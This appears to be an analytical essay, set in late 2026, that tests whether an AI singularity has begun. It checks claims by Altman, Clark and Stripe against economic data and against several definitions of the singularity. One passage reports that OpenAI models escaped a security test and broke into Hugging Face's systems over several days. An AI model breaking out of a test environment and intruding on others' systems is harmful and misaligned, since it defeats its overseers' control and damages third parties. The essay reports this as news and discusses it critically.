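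The rate at which Anthropic released leading models briefly seemed to be heading for infinity. Shivam repeats figures from Forbes in which the time between releases fell from 444 days to 186 and then 73, so each gap was about 40% as long as the one before. Had this continued, the next gaps would have been 29, 12 and 5 days, and infinitely many models would have appeared within seven weeks. Instead, the gap averaged about 60 days in 2026. Companies also choose when to give a model a new name, so faster releases need not mean faster progress.

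### Is there a surge of new firms?

The U.S. Census Bureau counts the applications American businesses make for a tax number when they start. The seasonally adjusted monthly figures below come from *Business Applications* (2026), a page on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service, and from the bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release* of 12 November.

| Month | Applications in 2025 | Applications in 2026 | Change |
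|---|---|---|---|
| April | 451,009 | 506,807 | +12.4% |
| May | 449,117 | 528,929 | +17.8% |
| June | 459,675 | 535,690 | +16.5% |
| July | 472,000 | 578,926 | +22.7% |
| October | 498,416 | 501,609 | +0.6% |

When Stripe wrote its letter in August, the latest official figure was the July record, so its claim of a boom was reasonable. By October, nearly all of the gain over the previous year had disappeared. The start date also fits poorly, since FRED shows slightly fewer applications in March 2026 than in December 2025, and fewer in each month from March to June than in November 2025.

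An application also doesn't guarantee that a business will open. The U.S. Census Bureau expects 27,867 of October's applications, or 5.6%, to become businesses with a payroll within a year. Business Report's *America's startup boom is real* reports that total applications reached a record 3.23 million in the first half of 2026, up 12.1%, and that the bureau projected 14.9% more new employers. But it also reports that applications naming a date for paying the first wages fell by 18.6%. Founders may be using AI instead of hiring, or more people may be registering side projects.

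Marginal Revolution's *More firms, more dynamism* (2026) makes a better case for Stripe by looking at revenue. Businesses that joined Stripe in 2025 were about 30% more likely to take in $1 million within a year of joining than those that joined in 2023, and about three times as likely as those that joined in 2019. These are clearly real businesses, but they are all Stripe customers, and fast-growing AI companies are especially likely to choose Stripe. Stripe attributes part of its customers' growth to this selection. Its chart would also rise if new firms switched to Stripe from other payment companies, so the chart and the official data can both be correct.

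Even the growth in business applications in the first half of 2026 would not be a singularity in any of the mathematical senses. At 12.1% a year, applications double about every six years. They jumped more during the pandemic, rising by more than half between 2019 and 2021, and stayed high afterwards. A definition that requires only an inflection in firm creation would therefore date the start of the singularity to 2020.

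FT Alphaville's *The silicon god delusion* criticizes Stripe for discussing the singularity only in terms of company formation. MBI Deep Dives' *Stripe's "Singularity" and the Divergence from Adyen* sets a standard of at least 5% growth in the whole economy, while official American forecasts stay below 2%. Stripe also invites its investors to imagine a world economy of a quadrillion dollars, about ten times its present size. Ordinary growth of 3% a year would reach that in 78 years without a singularity.

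### What a $44 trillion economy would mean

Clark's lecture also cited a scenario in which American output reaches about $44 trillion by 2030, compared with $30.77 trillion now. Asianet Newsable reports that he called it "singularity-esque". The increase is 43%, and over four years this requires

(44 / 30.77)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 9.4% growth a year.

An economy growing at that rate doubles in a little under eight years. No rich country has grown so fast for long in peacetime, but China averaged about 10% a year for three decades after 1980.

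The figure comes from Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's own institute. One of its five economists is Charles Jones, who also developed the weak-link argument. In their model, AI automates a growing share of knowledge work, which raises productivity and forces displaced workers to look for other occupations. They consider three scenarios:

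- *Modest:* AI adds less than half a percentage point to yearly growth by 2030.
- *Substantial:* AI could do half of all knowledge work by 2030, though firms still do most of it without AI, and the economy grows at twice its normal rate.
- *Extreme:* AI is more productive than people at the vast majority of knowledge-work tasks and does nearly all of them on its own.

The $44 trillion figure comes from the extreme scenario. State of AI's *Anthropic Modeled the Future AI Economy* (2026) reports that output in 2030 is 32.4% higher than it would be without AI, and that growth reaches 15.4% in the final year. The United States grew faster than that in each year from 1941 to 1943, when it was arming for war. The 15.4% rate is also below Nordhaus's 20% threshold. Growth accelerates in this scenario, but the model stops in 2030, so it doesn't show whether the acceleration would continue or be limited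 by the tasks that AI cannot do.

The scenario is not evidence that the singularity has begun, because it assumes much of what Clark would need to show. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says the scenario "would likely require recursively self-improving AI", which firms would also have to adopt quickly. The economists present it as one possibility, not a forecast. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) adds that the model calculates only what the economy could produce. If millions of people lost their incomes, there might not be enough buyers for that output.

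### What the critics said

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus checked the July announcements against several definitions. He found that people can still switch AI off, have not merged with it and can still look ahead. For Good's definition, he used his earlier list of ten tasks that an AI as good as the best humans should manage, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay or making a Nobel-calibre discovery. By his count, current systems can do at most two. The November results in mathematics may raise that number, but Good's definition requires a machine that surpasses people at everything, which is still a long way off.

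Marcus is less convincing on control. Earlier in July, OpenAI's models had escaped a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Marcus replies that a human started the test and that OpenAI had left its usual safeguards off. Both are true, but starting a process doesn't mean one controls it afterwards. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the attacker over several days.

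James Barrat, who has long written about the dangers of AI, drew the opposite conclusion from the same event. He agreed with Altman because he thought AI had "slipped from our control". The breach is a good reason to worry about safety, but escaping control does not take great intelligence. The Morris worm, a short program that nobody would call intelligent, would have met Barrat's test in 1988, when it spread through the internet much faster than its author had intended.

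Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been crossed. He pointed out that Altman did not expect AI to be doing a large part of OpenAI's research before March 2028. Another computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy, objected that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". Both men are using Good's definition, and by that definition they are right. Their objections don't apply to Clark's claim, because he defines the singularity by rapid progress.

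The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Bostrom at length, and his comments are harder to place on one side. He compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, a point of no return that a falling traveller crosses without noticing anything special. He sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thinks current systems can't keep learning. He says using one is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

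If Bostrom is right, people's sense of how much has changed is not evidence for or against a singularity. However, a traveller who knew the black hole's mass could calculate where the horizon was. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the mass is the returns to AI research, which Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that from any point on an exponential curve, the part ahead looks impossibly steep and the part behind looks flat, so feeling that we are at a critical moment proves nothing. Altman uses the same fact in his essay to reassure readers that living through the singularity will feel manageable. Seth's use is better, because if the curve looks the same from every point, how it looks now is no reason to say that the takeoff has just started.

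### The verdict, definition by definition

| Definition | Verdict in late 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps to build better AI (Altman's essay, Bauschard) | Met | AI companies use their own models in research |
| A machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work (Good) | Not met | People are still better at many tasks |
| Superhuman intelligence drives progress (Vinge) | Not met | Systems excel in some fields, and people still direct most research |
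| AI that rapidly builds ever smarter AI (Chalmers) | Undecided | Estimates of the feedback are too rough |
| Much faster science as a whole (Clark) | Undecided | Strong results in mathematics, but no overall measure |
| Nobody can foresee the future (prediction horizon) | Undecided | No agreed test |
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Not met | The price of computing is not falling faster than before |
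| The fastest change in history (Modis) | Undecided | A peak shows only afterwards |
| People merge with machines | Not met | Implants restore lost abilities in a few patients |
| Infinite population or output | Not met | Both are finite and growing more slowly than the curves require |
| A new growth mode, or growth above 20% a year | Not met | The economy is growing at an ordinary rate |
| A lasting break in firm creation (Stripe) | Not met in American data | October's applications were almost level with the year before |
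| Most people cannot earn a living (Chace) | Not met | Employment is still high |
| Institutions do not survive in their present form (Shanahan) | Undecided | No threshold for how much change is enough |

The evidence clearly meets only one definition of the singularity, the use of tools to make better tools, and that definition is the easiest to meet. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that people have done this since the flint age. Programmers have long used compilers, which translate code into instructions for a machine, to build better compilers. A loop of improvement that speeds itself up would be new, and whether one has begun is one of the undecided cases.

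A few definitions outside the table describe events that are long past. Hanson counts farming and industry as earlier singularities, and Shalizi thinks the singularity was over by 1918.

### Why groups prefer the definitions they do

People who expect a singularity have organised around it, and they have tended to define it according to their aims. In 1991 Mark Potts, one of a group of technological optimists called the Extropians, coined "Singularitarian" for anyone who believed in the singularity. The word later came to mean an activist who tries to bring it about. In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote principles for such activists and co-founded the Singularity Institute to build superintelligence. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a very intelligent machine might not be kind. A definition based on economic growth is of little use to an organisation that wants to build a superintelligence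 or make one safe.

Kurzweil defines a Singularitarian as someone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life. This personal focus suits a definition of the singularity that includes longer lives and new bodies, but it also leads critics to compare the idea to religion. The best-known example is the novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase "the rapture for nerds."

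Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed this comparison in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers saw the world as divided between good and evil, felt out of place in it, and expected a new world where the faithful would live in purified bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in Moravec and Kurzweil, who hope to escape the body's limits by moving minds into machines. He also argued that such promises bring prestige and money to robotics. The pattern fits these two writers well but not the economists, because a forecast of 20% growth involves no hope of salvation.

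In a 2012 history of transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology, the sociologist James Hughes traced its hopes to the seventeenth century. He argues that people first expressed the wish to transform human life through religion and magic, and that the Enlightenment turned it towards science. His account helps to explain why the singularity attracts people who want to escape death. It doesn't show whether they will succeed, because a hope with religious roots can still be fulfilled by science, as the hope for cures was by antibiotics.

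Companies have commercial reasons to announce a singularity. Stripe used its letter to explain its purchase of OpenRouter, which directs customers' requests to different AI models, and to present its private ownership as an advantage in unpredictable times. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) took this to mean that Stripe was unlikely to list on the stock market soon. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the technology that is said to be bringing the singularity about. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" but treats his essay as a serious argument.

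That is the right way to read it, because a speaker with a stake in a claim can still be correct. People with a stake in AI also take different positions. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, profits enormously from the AI boom, yet he dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". In July, more than 1,100 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development, which seems to go against their employers' commercial interests.

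A speaker's motive matters most when only the speaker can see the evidence. Anyone can check a published proof or the Census Bureau's figures, whatever the person citing them stands to gain. It is harder to check Clark's statement that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. Stripe gives no figure for the "huge increase" in new firms that it reports.
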